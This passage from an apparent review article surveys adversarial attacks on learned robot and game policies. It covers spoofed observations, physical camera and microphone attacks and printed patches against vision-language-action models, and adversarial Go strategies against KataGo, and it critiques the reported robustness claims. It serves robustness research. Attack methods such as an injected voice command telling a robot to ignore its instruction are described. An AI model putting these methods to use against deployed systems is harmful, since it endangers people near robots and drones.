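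Comparing the two ordinary methods comes closest to that test, although one of them adds memory. On Ant and HalfCheetah, the policy with the higher clean return also did better under attack, but on Hopper and Walker2d it did worse. All eight policies lost more than half of their clean return, and the four on Ant and HalfCheetah lost more than 100%, leaving them with negative returns.

A policy can achieve high returns both with and without an attack. In the 2020 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, one version of the smoothness penalty gave the highest returns in both conditions for Walker2d and for Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot. On Humanoid, the ordinary policy's return fell from 5,271 to 884 under the strongest attack, while the penalised policy's fell from 6,624 to 6,074. These results are evidence against a necessary trade-off between performance and robustness. They don't show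 that performance produces robustness, because the ordinary policy also performed well without an attack but was not robust, and only the penalised policy was trained for robustness.

A policy's measured return under attack also depends on how thoroughly researchers searched for an attack. The Ant policy with the smoothness penalty kept a return of 2,511 under the learned optimal adversary, but its return fell to −1,296 when Sun and colleagues attacked it with PA-AD. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) find that the training settings that produce the strongest attacker against one policy often produce an ineffective one against another. They therefore trained 2,328 attackers per policy, compared with the 30 to 200 typical of earlier work. A policy may rank as more robust than another simply because researchers tuned their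 attackers against the other one.

DreamerV3, a more recent type of agent, lost less performance. It learns a model of its environment and acts on an internal memory of past frames, not on the current image alone. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attacked it with full access to its network and an ε of 24/255, about 94 times the 0.001 that Huang and colleagues used. On a simulated walking task, an attack that maximised the change in action frame by frame lowered the return by only 1.84%. The strongest attack, which changed smoothly over time, lowered it by 26.07%.

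A single fixed pattern added to every frame lowered it by 23.25%, nearly as much. Memory seems to reduce the effect of brief, inconsistent errors more than that of persistent ones, and a spoofed sensor usually produces persistent errors. These results give some support to the view that more capable agents resist attacks better, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of capability from that of memory. The attacks also used only a few optimisation steps per frame, so attacks with more steps might do more damage.

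### Attacks on controllers trained to be safe

A policy can earn a high return while causing harm, so safe reinforcement learning tracks a separate safety cost, such as one point for each step above a speed limit, and trains the policy to maximise return while keeping that cost below a threshold. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* whether an attacker could make such a policy unsafe without any access to its network.

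Their attacker has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour, with the observations and actions at each step, and a simulator of the same task. The attacker uses these to build a substitute policy, a model that predicts the next observation, and a score for how much that predicted observation differs from safe behaviour. During the attack, the attacker reads each true observation and uses these models to choose a change within ε. The attacker does not know the real policy's parameters and never tests a candidate change on that policy.

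The tests covered a simulated car and a simulated drone, each driving in a circle or along a corridor, and a separate driving simulator called MetaDrive. At the largest ε shown for each task, the average safety cost per episode rose as follows:

| Task | Cost without attack | Cost under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Car, circle | 1.14 | 124.80 |
| Car, corridor | 0.10 | 256.62 |
| Drone, circle | 0.16 | 54.82 |
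| Drone, corridor | 0.00 | 256.14 |
| MetaDrive | 0.01 | 11.93 |

The corridor episodes last up to 300 steps, with a safety penalty of at most one point per step, so those policies broke a safety rule in most of the available steps. Across the five tasks and three values of ε, the attack beat random perturbations in 12 of 15 cases. In 7 cases it also beat attacks that used the policy's own critics.

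In MetaDrive, the return fell by only 4%, from 256.5 to 246.7, while the safety cost rose from almost zero to nearly 12. An operator who monitored only the return would barely notice the attack. Total safety cost can also be misleading, because it falls when episodes end early. When the drone flew in a circle, stronger attacks ended 94% of episodes early, which reduced the total cost even though violations per step kept rising.

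In 33 comparisons, attacks using recordings from another policy trained for the same task caused about as much safety cost as attacks using the target policy's own recordings, with a median ratio of 1.03. Keeping one controller's flight records secret therefore offers little protection if records of a similar controller are public.

Fan and colleagues also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack and in none of the 20 runs without an attack. The attacker changed the robot's internal encoding of the camera image and its speed and turning measurements. This assumes that the attacker has compromised the robot's computer rather than spoofed its camera.

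They tested three defences: adversarial training, a smoothness penalty like the one above, and deliberate corruption of the recordings before release. The table gives the average safety cost under attack at ε = 0.10 for the first two. Ranges cover different versions of a defence, and they trained only one policy per task for each version.

| Defence | Car, circle | Drone, circle | Drone, corridor |
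|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Training on attacks | 65.1–66.6 | 29.1–43.2 | 108.2–210.3 |
| Training on random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Smoothness penalty | 0.8–56.1 | 9.9–15.3 | 0.0–28.6 |

Adversarial training, which here includes training on random noise, helped with the car but made the drone less safe in the corridor. Only the smoothness penalty reduced the cost on every task, but it also reduced clean performance. In the drone corridor, its clean return was 553, compared with 1,137 for the undefended policy. The results for that task exclude one version because its clean return was close to zero.

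Corrupting the recordings did not reliably reduce the safety cost under attack. In the drone corridor, this cost ranged from 0.16 to 25 times its level with clean recordings. For the circling drone, it fell in 14 of 15 cases, but the same corruption made the recordings much less useful for training an honest imitator.

Policies that earned lower returns without an attack were sometimes more resistant to attack. In the car corridor, policies trained with a different algorithm drove well below the speed limit and had unattacked returns of 721 to 794, compared with 853 for the standard policy. Under attack, they had no safety cost at ε up to 0.10, and at ε = 0.20 their cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the standard policy. Slower driving leaves more room for error, as with the slower controller in the previous section, which never reached the wall.

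### GPS spoofing of a learned drone navigator

The experiments so far allow small changes to any number in the observation, but a GPS spoofer makes large changes to a few. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) models satellite-navigation spoofing of a learned drone policy as a constant position offset and treats it as a different kind of threat from perturbations computed with a policy's gradients.

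Jung and colleagues tested an attack that makes the drone's reported position drift. Their policy has the design described earlier, with a depth camera and a GPS-based distance and heading. It learned to fly in the AirSim simulator and chooses a speed and a turn every 0.1 seconds. In a first test, the attacker knew the policy and the depth image and could report any position. The drone hit an obstacle, though it reached its target when there was no attack.

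A second test, in another simulator, limited the attacker to false GPS readings that PX4, a widely used autopilot, would accept. The researchers shifted the false position gradually to stay below the threshold at which PX4 rejects a reading. The paper gives two values for the shift per three seconds, 0.0003 and 0.00003 degrees. The total error of about 0.00035 degrees after 35 seconds fits the smaller value, which is roughly 1 metre per second.

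They then applied a drift of 0.1 metres every 0.1 seconds to the learned policy's position input. The obstacle was 100 metres ahead, and the target was 50 metres beyond it, either directly behind or 30 metres to one side. The drone hit the obstacle in both layouts, even though the attack left its depth image accurate. At an assumed flying speed of 5 metres per second, the position error would reach 20 metres by the time the drone got to the obstacle.

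Jung and colleagues attribute the strong influence of the position inputs to their place near the network's output, but they did not test other network designs. They show individual flights but give no success rate. They tested the autopilot and the policy separately, so the experiment does not show how a complete drone would respond as its false position and its real movement affected each other. The attacker also had to know the drone's true position, for example from radar. They tested only one policy, so the collisions do not show whether a more skilled policy would have avoided the obstacle.

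## Imitation-learned policies and large robot models under attack

The policies in the previous section learned by trial and error, but robot arms often learn by behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to imitate recordings of an expert. These recordings contain only unspoofed sensor readings, so a policy can fit them perfectly and still respond to a slightly altered image with a very different action.

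Another gap in the recording is that it contains few examples of bringing the gripper back on course, because a skilled operator rarely lets it drift 5 centimetres off. An observation attack exploits both gaps. The false image causes a wrong action, which moves the arm to a place the expert never visited, where even an unaltered image is unlike those in the recording.

A policy with a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each step of a 200-step task averages 0.2 wrong steps per attempt if it recovers at once, and about 19 if it never recovers. Doubling the task's length doubles the first number but nearly quadruples the second, to about 71. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) use this roughly quadratic growth to explain why robot models trained on fixed recordings tolerate so little error in their actions. Action noise at 2.5% of the maximum allowable value cut one large model's success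 rate to 52.4%, and noise at 5% made it fail completely.

Guo and his co-authors add that errors grow only linearly for policies that learn by interacting with their environment, because those policies can partly correct themselves. But this interaction teaches them to recover from real displacements. It did not protect the reinforcement-learning policies in the previous section, whose sensors kept giving false readings.

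### One fixed pattern against five algorithms

Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, attacked five behaviour-cloning algorithms on a simulated robot arm. All five use the same type of image encoder but choose actions differently:

- Vanilla BC outputs a single action and trains on its squared difference from the expert's.
- LSTM-GMM adds a memory of earlier observations and outputs a probability distribution over actions.
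- Implicit behaviour cloning (IBC) learns to score pairs of observations and actions, then searches a sample of candidate actions for the one with the best score.
- Diffusion Policy starts from random numbers and refines them in many small steps into a short sequence of actions.
- VQ-BET uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict coded chunks of movement, and then adds a fine correction.

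The attacker knows the policy's parameters and searches for the one pattern δ, with no pixel value above ε, that most raises the average training loss over the recording. The attacker then adds this pattern to every camera frame, with no further computation while the robot moves. ε was 16/256 of the brightness range, and the robot's joint measurements stayed accurate.

In the Lift task, the arm picks up a small cube. In Can, it moves a drinks can from a large bin to a smaller one, and in Square, it fits a square nut over a rod. Each success rate in the table comes from 150 trials, 50 for each of three random seeds.

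| Algorithm | Lift, clean | Lift, attacked | Can, clean | Can, attacked | Square, clean | Square, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BC | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| LSTM-GMM | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| IBC | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Diffusion Policy | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| VQ-BET | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.02 |

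The Square results are the clearest evidence here that performing well without an attack does not make a policy robust. Diffusion Policy succeeds almost twice as often as Vanilla BC when there is no attack, but both almost always fail under attack.

IBC seems to be the exception, since it lost only 7 percentage points on Lift. Its small drops on Can and Square mean little, because it almost never succeeded on those tasks even without the attack. Kalra and colleagues write that the attack cut success by over 90% across all algorithms on Can and Square, but this is true only of the other four. Their summary figure of at least 65% on every task is an average over the five algorithms, whose individual losses on Lift range from 9% to 100% of clean success.

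Diffusion Policy and VQ-BET had the highest clean success on Lift and also did better under attack than Vanilla BC and LSTM-GMM. This is weak evidence that capability helps, because the attacked results varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of 0.34 and 0.35 against means of 0.47 and 0.41.

How much error the task allows seems to matter more than the algorithm. Without an attack, Diffusion Policy succeeds at nearly the same rate on all three tasks (1.00, 0.97 and 0.96), so an operator would judge it equally dependable on each from these figures. Under attack, it still lifts the cube about half the time but never moves the can. Kalra and colleagues explain that Lift has a larger margin for error, so a gripper slightly off target can still pick up the cube.

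They conjecture that IBC and Diffusion Policy resist attack better because both choose actions partly at random. They also suggest that IBC gains some redundancy from its training, which compares the expert's action with many alternatives. In Diffusion Policy, they suggest, the fixed pattern pushes every refinement step the same way. They did not test these explanations separately. The attack may be poorly suited to IBC, since it raises a training loss while the robot acts by searching over candidate actions. A stronger attack might find weaknesses that this one missed, as happened with the reinforcement-learning policies.

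### Patterns that transfer between policies

An attacker without access to the target can compute the pattern on another policy. Kalra and colleagues tried this between separately trained copies of the same algorithm and between different algorithms. The table shows success rates on Square. It omits IBC as a target because IBC fails at this task even without an attack.

| Pattern computed on | Vanilla BC | LSTM-GMM | Diffusion Policy | VQ-BET |
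|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random noise) | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Vanilla BC | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| LSTM-GMM | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| IBC | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| VQ-BET | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.10 |

A pattern computed on another copy of Diffusion Policy cuts the policy's success to 0.12, though it looks robust to patterns from the other four algorithms. That apparent robustness comes largely from a mismatch between the attacker's substitute model and the target. It also depends on the task. On the Can task, a pattern computed on Vanilla BC reduced Diffusion Policy's success to 0.31. On the Square task, among patterns computed on a different algorithm from the target's, those from Diffusion Policy did the most damage to each of the other three targets.

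On Lift, random noise alone reduced LSTM-GMM's success rate from 0.95 to 0.41, while Vanilla BC, Diffusion Policy and VQ-BET still succeeded every time. The largest transfer effect Kalra and colleagues report on that task is also for LSTM-GMM, whose success rate fell by 88%, from 0.95 to 0.11. Random noise of the same size would have caused more than half of that reduction.

LSTM-GMM's memory did not protect it. The agent with memory described in the previous section withstood frame-by-frame attacks fairly well but lost much more performance when the pattern was fixed across frames. A fixed pattern corrupts the remembered frames as well as the current one.

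### Vision-language-action models

The policies above learn one task each. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large pretrained model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions, so one model can perform many tasks. Li, Yin and colleagues (*Vision-Language-Action Safety*, 2026) describe three parts of a VLA. A visual encoder turns images into numerical features. A language model combines these features with the instruction and, in some systems, with proprioception, the robot's measurements of its own joints and gripper. An action decoder then produces the robot's commands.

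Training begins with images and text from the internet and continues with robot demonstrations, usually by behaviour cloning. The first stage gives the model a much broader knowledge of objects and scenes. The second stage, which connects that knowledge to movements, still uses an expert's honest observations. (An attacker could also poison the demonstrations, but that is a different threat, because it changes the policy itself.)

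*Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four VLAs against physical sensor attacks. OpenVLA generates actions as tokens, much the way a language model generates words. OpenVLA-OFT is a version that outputs continuous movements. π0 ("pi-zero") produces movements by flow matching, a step-by-step refinement similar to Diffusion Policy's, and π0-fast is a related model that generates tokens.

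The attacker has no knowledge of the model and interferes only with the robot's cameras and microphone. Six attacks affect the cameras:

- Laser blinding saturates the image sensor.
- Light projection adds a false picture to the scene or the lens.
- A laser colour strip paints a coloured band across the frame.
- An electromagnetic (EM) colour strip makes bands of the image decode in the wrong colours.
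- EM truncation cuts out part of the frame and joins the rest together wrongly.
- Ultrasound blur disturbs the motion sensor that stabilises the image, so the camera corrects for movement that did not happen.

The two microphone attacks drown out the spoken instruction or add a false one to it.

Lu and colleagues simulated these effects at three strengths, partly from recordings of real attacks, so that they could run thousands of trials. They used LIBERO, a robot simulator with four suites of tasks. Spatial varies the arrangement of objects, Object varies the objects, Goal varies the instruction within a fixed scene, and Long requires long sequences of movements. They then attacked a real Franka Panda arm equipped with two cameras and a microphone, while each model used the arm to try to pick up and place a block.

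Each percentage in the table is the average simulated success rate over the four suites, with camera attacks at full strength. The number after it is how many of ten trials on the real arm succeeded.

| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77%, 5/10 | 97%, 8/10 | 94%, 10/10 | 86%, 10/10 |
| Laser blinding | 0%, 0/10 | 48%, 0/10 | 53%, 0/10 | 61%, 0/10 |
| Light projection | 39%, 0/10 | 93%, 1/10 | 91%, 1/10 | 84%, 0/10 |
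| EM colour strip | 46%, 0/10 | 96%, 0/10 | 93%, 6/10 | 84%, 0/10 |
| EM truncation | 2%, 0/10 | 66%, 0/10 | 76%, 0/10 | 76%, 0/10 |
| Laser colour strip | 6%, 0/10 | 83%, 0/10 | 76%, 3/10 | 78%, 0/10 |
| Ultrasound blur | 0%, 0/10 | 45%, 0/10 | 61%, 1/10 | 68%, 0/10 |
| Voice drowned out | 0%, 0/10 | 62%, 7/10 | 18%, 0/10 | 38%, 3/10 |
| False voice command | 47%, 3/10 | 2%, 0/10 | 78%, 9/10 | 86%, 9/10 |

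### Better models or more sensors

In simulation, OpenVLA has the lowest success rate without an attack and fails most often under every camera attack. Lu and colleagues attribute the other models' greater resistance to their sensors. OpenVLA-OFT combines several cameras with proprioception, and the π0 models also use several cameras. Because OpenVLA differs from the others in both capability and sensors, the experiment cannot show whether capability itself improves resistance.

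The other three models are slightly more comparable, since they all use several cameras. Averaged over the six camera attacks at full strength, OpenVLA-OFT's success falls from 97% to 72%, π0's from 94% to 75%, and π0-fast's from 86% to 75%. The models that performed better without an attack lost more. This is the opposite of what one would expect if better clean performance came with more robustness, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

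An extra sensor can also become a weak point. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLAs under 22 kinds of disturbance, including missing proprioception. In the most severe version of that disturbance, OpenVLA-OFT kept 7% of its undisturbed success rate, and two other models kept 5% and less than 1%. The remaining four, including π0's successor π0.5, succeeded about as often as in the mildest version. Proprioception may well help OpenVLA-OFT when a camera is under attack, but the model depends on it heavily.

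Some of the simulated robustness may come from memorisation. Attacks on an input have little effect on a policy that hardly uses it, as with the filter that ignored its sensor. Lu and colleagues suggest that the π0 models have memorised how scenes, instructions and actions go together, which would let them finish a task despite a damaged image. The microphone results suggest the same for OpenVLA-OFT. With no usable instruction, it still succeeds in 98% of trials in the Object suite, where each scene suggests one task, but in only 10% in the Goal suite, where the same scene can call for different tasks.

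The false voice command, which told the robot to ignore its instruction and not move, had the reverse effect. OpenVLA-OFT, which had the highest success rate in simulation without attacks, followed the command so reliably that its success rate fell to 2%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a component that makes the instruction influence image processing more strongly, which improves the model's ability to follow instructions, including an attacker's.

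### The simulator and the real arm

On the real arm, the advantage of the stronger models almost disappears. OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0-fast together succeeded in 28 of 30 trials without an attack, but in only 12 of 180 (7%) across the six camera attacks. In the simulator, their average success rate under full-strength attacks was 74%. π0 accounts for 11 of the 12 successes on the real arm, most of them under the colour strips. All four models failed every trial under laser blinding and EM truncation.

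Lu and colleagues nevertheless describe a "strong alignment" between the simulator and the arm. That is fair for the microphone attacks, where the arm's results roughly follow the simulated ones, and for OpenVLA, which does badly in both, but not for the camera results of the other three models. Under light projection at full strength, π0 succeeded in 77% to 98% of simulated trials, depending on the suite, but in only 1 of 10 on the arm. If its true success rate on the arm were 77%, the chance of one success or none in 10 trials would be about 1 in 70,000.

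Several differences could explain the gap. The researchers fine-tuned the arm's models on one hour of demonstrations of a single task, so these policies may have been more fragile than the simulated ones. The real projector and laser may also have degraded the image more than their simulated versions did. Whatever the cause, a high success rate under a simulated sensor attack poorly predicted performance on the robot.

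The failures could be dangerous too. Grippers released objects in mid-air, arms struck objects and their surroundings, and some arms picked up the wrong item or moved erratically.

### Training the models on attacked images

Lu and colleagues then trained the four models further on data in which 30% of the examples contained a simulated camera attack of random type and strength. The table gives OpenVLA's success rates in per cent before and after this training, with attacks at medium strength.

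| Attack | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 → 81.8 | 88.4 → 85.4 | 79.2 → 76.8 | 53.7 → 50.6 |
| Laser blinding | 68.2 → 78.8 | 61.0 → 84.0 | 64.4 → 76.6 | 16.4 → 42.2 |
| Light projection | 59.4 → 66.2 | 70.0 → 74.4 | 26.4 → 28.4 | 14.0 → 11.8 |
| EM colour strip | 34.8 → 72.0 | 62.8 → 76.0 | 53.4 → 63.6 | 19.4 → 34.8 |
| EM truncation | 4.6 → 35.6 | 0.6 → 3.4 | 11.6 → 23.4 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
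| Laser colour strip | 44.6 → 82.0 | 34.0 → 85.2 | 17.4 → 69.2 | 1.6 → 36.2 |
| Ultrasound blur | 0.2 → 56.8 | 0.0 → 66.6 | 0.0 → 46.2 | 0.0 → 8.0 |

The training lowered OpenVLA's clean success by about 3 points, which matches the average drop that Lu and colleagues report. Averaged over all four models, the drop in their results is closer to 1.4 points, although π0 lost nearly 8 on the Long suite. Under ultrasound blur, the training raised OpenVLA's success by up to 67 points. The more capable models benefited too, with OpenVLA-OFT's success on Long under blur rising from 36.2% to 92.2%.

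The gains were very uneven. OpenVLA barely improved under EM truncation in the Object suite and got slightly worse under light projection in Long. Medium-strength truncation deletes a fifth of the image's rows, and a model that relies on one view may be unable to recover what they contained. OpenVLA-OFT, which has additional cameras, improved from 74.0% to 96.6% under EM truncation in Object. This suggests that training can teach a model to use the remaining information but can't replace what the attack removed.

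Lu and colleagues describe the training as a defence against "out-of-distribution" disturbances, meaning ones unlike the normal training data. However, the test attacks came from the same six families as the training attacks, so the results do not show how the models would handle other kinds of attack. The results also come from the simulator, which greatly overestimated how robust the undefended models would be on the arm.

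### Printed patches

In a patch attack, the attacker can change the pixels in a small part of the image by any amount. The attacker can print the pattern and place it in the camera's view without touching the camera or the robot.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, printed an 18-centimetre square pattern and mounted it in the workspace of a real robot arm running OpenVLA. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle in a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving an object between two bowls. Each figure comes from 50 trials. The attacker needed some inside information about the model but observed only the beginning of a task before finalising the patch.

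The published arm results include no test with a blank or random patch of the same size, so the mere presence of an unfamiliar object may have caused some of the failures. In simulation, the method made OpenVLA fail in 81% of trials and made Hume, a VLA with a different architecture, fail about as often. Compressing or blurring the images reduced OpenVLA's failure rate by less than 2 percentage points.

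Other models look much more robust than OpenVLA, at least against an attack originally designed for OpenVLA. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested one patch method on three VLAs in the same simulator. OpenVLA failed in every trial, SpatialVLA in 55% and π0-fast in 25%. In tests on a real arm with a printed patch, π0-fast failed in 42.5% of trials. These figures include failures that would have occurred without a patch.

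Li and his co-authors attribute the differences to how each model converts movements into tokens, since OpenVLA uses a simpler scheme. That would make robustness a side effect of a design choice, not of general capability. Their other results also show how much the ranking depends on the attack. One attack designed to freeze the robot in place succeeded in 60% of trials against π0-fast. Another with the same aim never succeeded against π0-fast but succeeded in 79% of trials against OpenVLA.

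### Are flow-matching models really robust?

The best evidence for capable VLAs comes from tests with ordinary disturbances such as noise, blur and unclear instructions. Guo and colleagues tested three models under 17 such disturbances and found that π0 outperformed OpenVLA by 27.9% and π0-fast by 5.1%. Because π0 and π0-fast share the same underlying vision-language model, the researchers attribute π0's lead to how it generates actions.

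In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, models that performed better without disturbances also tended to perform better with them. The seven models succeeded in 79% to 97% of clean trials and 40% to 63% of disturbed trials, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between the two success rates. π0.5 was the best in both conditions and UniVLA the worst. Models with higher clean success also tended to keep a larger share of it under disturbance. There are exceptions, such as GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA, which both had 95% clean success but reached 57% and 50% with disturbances. The models also differ in design and training, so we cannot conclude from this correlation that capability caused the robustness.

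None of this involved an attacker who searches for the worst image. Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, a preprint, argue that the reported robustness of flow-matching models is "largely illusory" because earlier attacks ignored how these models generate actions. π0 starts from random noise and builds a sequence of movements in K = 10 steps:

next draft = current draft + (1/K) × v(current draft, observation)

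The network v estimates the direction in which to change the draft. Since each step starts from the result of the previous one, an early error can carry into the later steps. Tae and Lee therefore designed a patch to distort v at the first step. It covers about 2% of the image from the robot's wrist camera, and the same patch works for all tasks.

They measured the share of the clean success rate that each attack removed, so failures that also happen without an attack do not count. The table shows the average over the four LIBERO suites, with patch widths in pixels.

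| Patch | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | 3.7% (32) | 6.5% (64) |
| Designed to change the final action | 13.2% (32) | 30.5% (64) |
| Designed to disrupt the image features | 25.3% (64) | 1.5% (64) |
| Designed to distort the first step | 99.8% (32) | 99.3% (64) |

For the same models and tasks, the last row contradicts the first three, which on their own suggest that π0 is fairly robust and that π0.5 is almost unaffected by one type of attack. In the five π0 runs that Tae and Lee examined closely, the robot closed its gripper within the first seven control steps, long before it reached an object, and then moved around without grasping anything.

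These results also weaken the conjecture that random action selection protects a policy. π0 starts every action sequence from fresh random noise, yet a single fixed patch made it fail almost every time.

The patch's effect on π0 depended heavily on how far its pixels could move from their starting colours. On a scale from 0 to 1, a patch limited to changes of 0.05 removed at most 8.2% of π0's clean success, while one limited to 0.1 removed 97%. An evaluation that stopped at 0.05 would have missed the weakness.

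"Largely illusory" is still too strong as a general verdict. A random patch did little harm, so the finding that π0 copes well with ordinary disturbances can stand alongside the finding that it fails against an optimised patch. The attack also has limits:

- The attacker needs the model's parameters to design the patch. A patch designed on π0 removed at most 9% of π0.5's clean success, and one designed on π0.5 removed 25% of π0's.
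- All the tests took place in simulation, with the patch inserted into the image at a fixed position. A real sticker would also have to survive changes in lighting and printing.
- Strong image compression reduced the damage to between 0% and 12% in three suites, and to between 16% and 21% in Long. When the attacker took the compression into account, the damage rose from 2% to 28.7% in one test, still far below the original level.

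π0.5 did resist somewhat better than its predecessor. Tae and Lee needed a patch with four times the area to defeat it, and patches from other models affected it less. An attacker with access to its parameters and room for the larger patch still caused it to fail at almost every task it could otherwise do.

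## Whether scale, reasoning and superhuman skill bring robustness

In the previous section, the more capable robot models coped better with ordinary disturbances but failed against an optimised patch. Those models differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of capability. Researchers outside robotics have tested this effect more directly, by attacking programs that play games far better than humans and by comparing models of different sizes from the same family.

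There are good reasons to expect more capable policies to be more robust. A network that recognises a corridor by its layout, rather than by the exact values of a few pixels, should give the same output when those pixels change. A policy that can predict a drone's motion should detect readings that no real flight could produce. If the features that improve performance on clean inputs also withstand attacks, ordinary progress will make policies more robust.

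Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, set out two versions of the argument that more capable models will be more robust. One is that robustness is part of general capability, since a model that resists attacks has better representations and generalises to harder cases. The other is that a superintelligent system would not fall for tiny pixel changes, so scaling will solve the problem. They also list the replies that average and worst-case performance differ, just as resistance to poison doesn't make a person more intelligent, and that attackers improve along with defenders. Ren and colleagues call the arguments on both sides dubious and propose measuring the relationship between capability and robustness instead.

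### Robustness tests that track capability

One study combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score. It then computed the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on several robustness tests. For 63 image classifiers, it used accuracy on ImageNet as the measure of capability.

| Robustness test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
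|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs that are hard to classify | 0.98 |
| ANLI | Text problems chosen because they fooled earlier models | 0.82 |
| AdvGLUE | Text altered to fool earlier models | 0.66 |
| AdvGLUE++ | Text altered by stronger attacks | 0.46 |
| GCG | Harmful requests with an optimised string added | −0.28 |
| Human jailbreaks | Harmful requests in templates that people wrote | −0.31 |
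| PGD | Pixel changes of up to 8/255, computed from gradients | −0.42 |
| TAP | Harmful requests that a language model rewrites | −0.43 |

The first four rows support the claim that more capable models are more robust, but they measure performance under attack rather than the drop from clean performance. A model that is better at a task will usually also do better when the task is corrupted. Capability has a correlation of 0.62 with scores on the ordinary test tasks behind AdvGLUE and 0.66 with scores on the altered ones, so the 0.66 may reflect only skill at the task.

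The negative correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With 26 models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.39 in either direction to be distinguishable from zero, and only TAP does among the three tests with harmful requests. Those tests also measure whether a model refuses a request rather than whether it misreads a scene. The PGD result comes from classifiers that were all adversarially trained, so it may show how much accuracy their designers gave up for robustness. It can't show how robustness changes as ordinary classifiers improve.

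### Superhuman skill at Go

The board game Go should be a favourable case for robustness. The best programs play far better than people, and an attacker can only make legal moves. The programs learn by playing against themselves, so they always train against an opponent that is trying to win. Even the weak claim from the theoretical section, that the training objective doesn't reward robustness, doesn't seem to apply.

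In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then looks ahead from the most promising moves. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

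Wang and colleagues trained an adversary by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see the network's parameters. Trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, it won more than 99% of games against KataGo without search and more than 97% when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman.

The adversary beat KataGo even though it is a weak player that amateurs can beat. It gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the whole group because KataGo doesn't detect the threat in time. Human experts have learned this strategy and used it to beat several superhuman Go programs.

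These games show that a policy can have very high average skill without worst-case robustness, even in a game where training already includes an opponent. They do not show that spoofing works against a skilled policy, because KataGo received the true board position throughout.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three defences. KataGo's developer had already applied the first, which was to start some training games from positions that contain the ring pattern. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an adversary and a defended KataGo took turns training against each other. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods.

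| KataGo version or replacement | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 4,096 | 97% |
| Undefended | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against the last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, against a newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, against the same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
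| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

More search helps, since the same undefended network loses less often at 10 million visits than at 4,096, but it still loses most of its games even with over 2,000 times as much search. Adversarial training helps too. After the nine rounds, the program almost always beat the new adversary once it had 4,096 visits, although another adversary still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits.

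Both kinds of adversarial training worked well against attacks already seen in training. New adversaries then found variants of these attacks, often using a small fraction of the defender's training computation. Most variants changed only the size of the ring or the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues note that people find all of them about equally easy to defend against, so the program seems to have learned particular shapes rather than the general idea of a ring. One adversary also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and won 91% of games with it at 512 visits.

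### Two meaningless stones

An earlier experiment by Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), reported in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, came closer to an observation attack. They added one or two stones to positions from recorded games, in places where the stones made no difference to the outcome. A program with a much deeper search checked that each player's chances stayed the same. They counted the attack as a success only if the target played correctly in the original position and made a clearly worse move in the altered one.

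With two extra stones, the attack succeeded against networks without search more than 90% of the time. It also made KataGo choose a losing move in 58% of the recorded games when KataGo used 50 search simulations per move. Amateur players agreed that about 90% of the examples they checked were obvious mistakes.

The search failed to correct the network because it mostly explores moves that the network rates highly. In one example, the extra stones lowered the network's rating of the right move so far that the search did not discover the move's value in 50 simulations. More simulations generally made the attack harder. The safety filter in the first section had a similar weakness because it calculated correctly from a false position.

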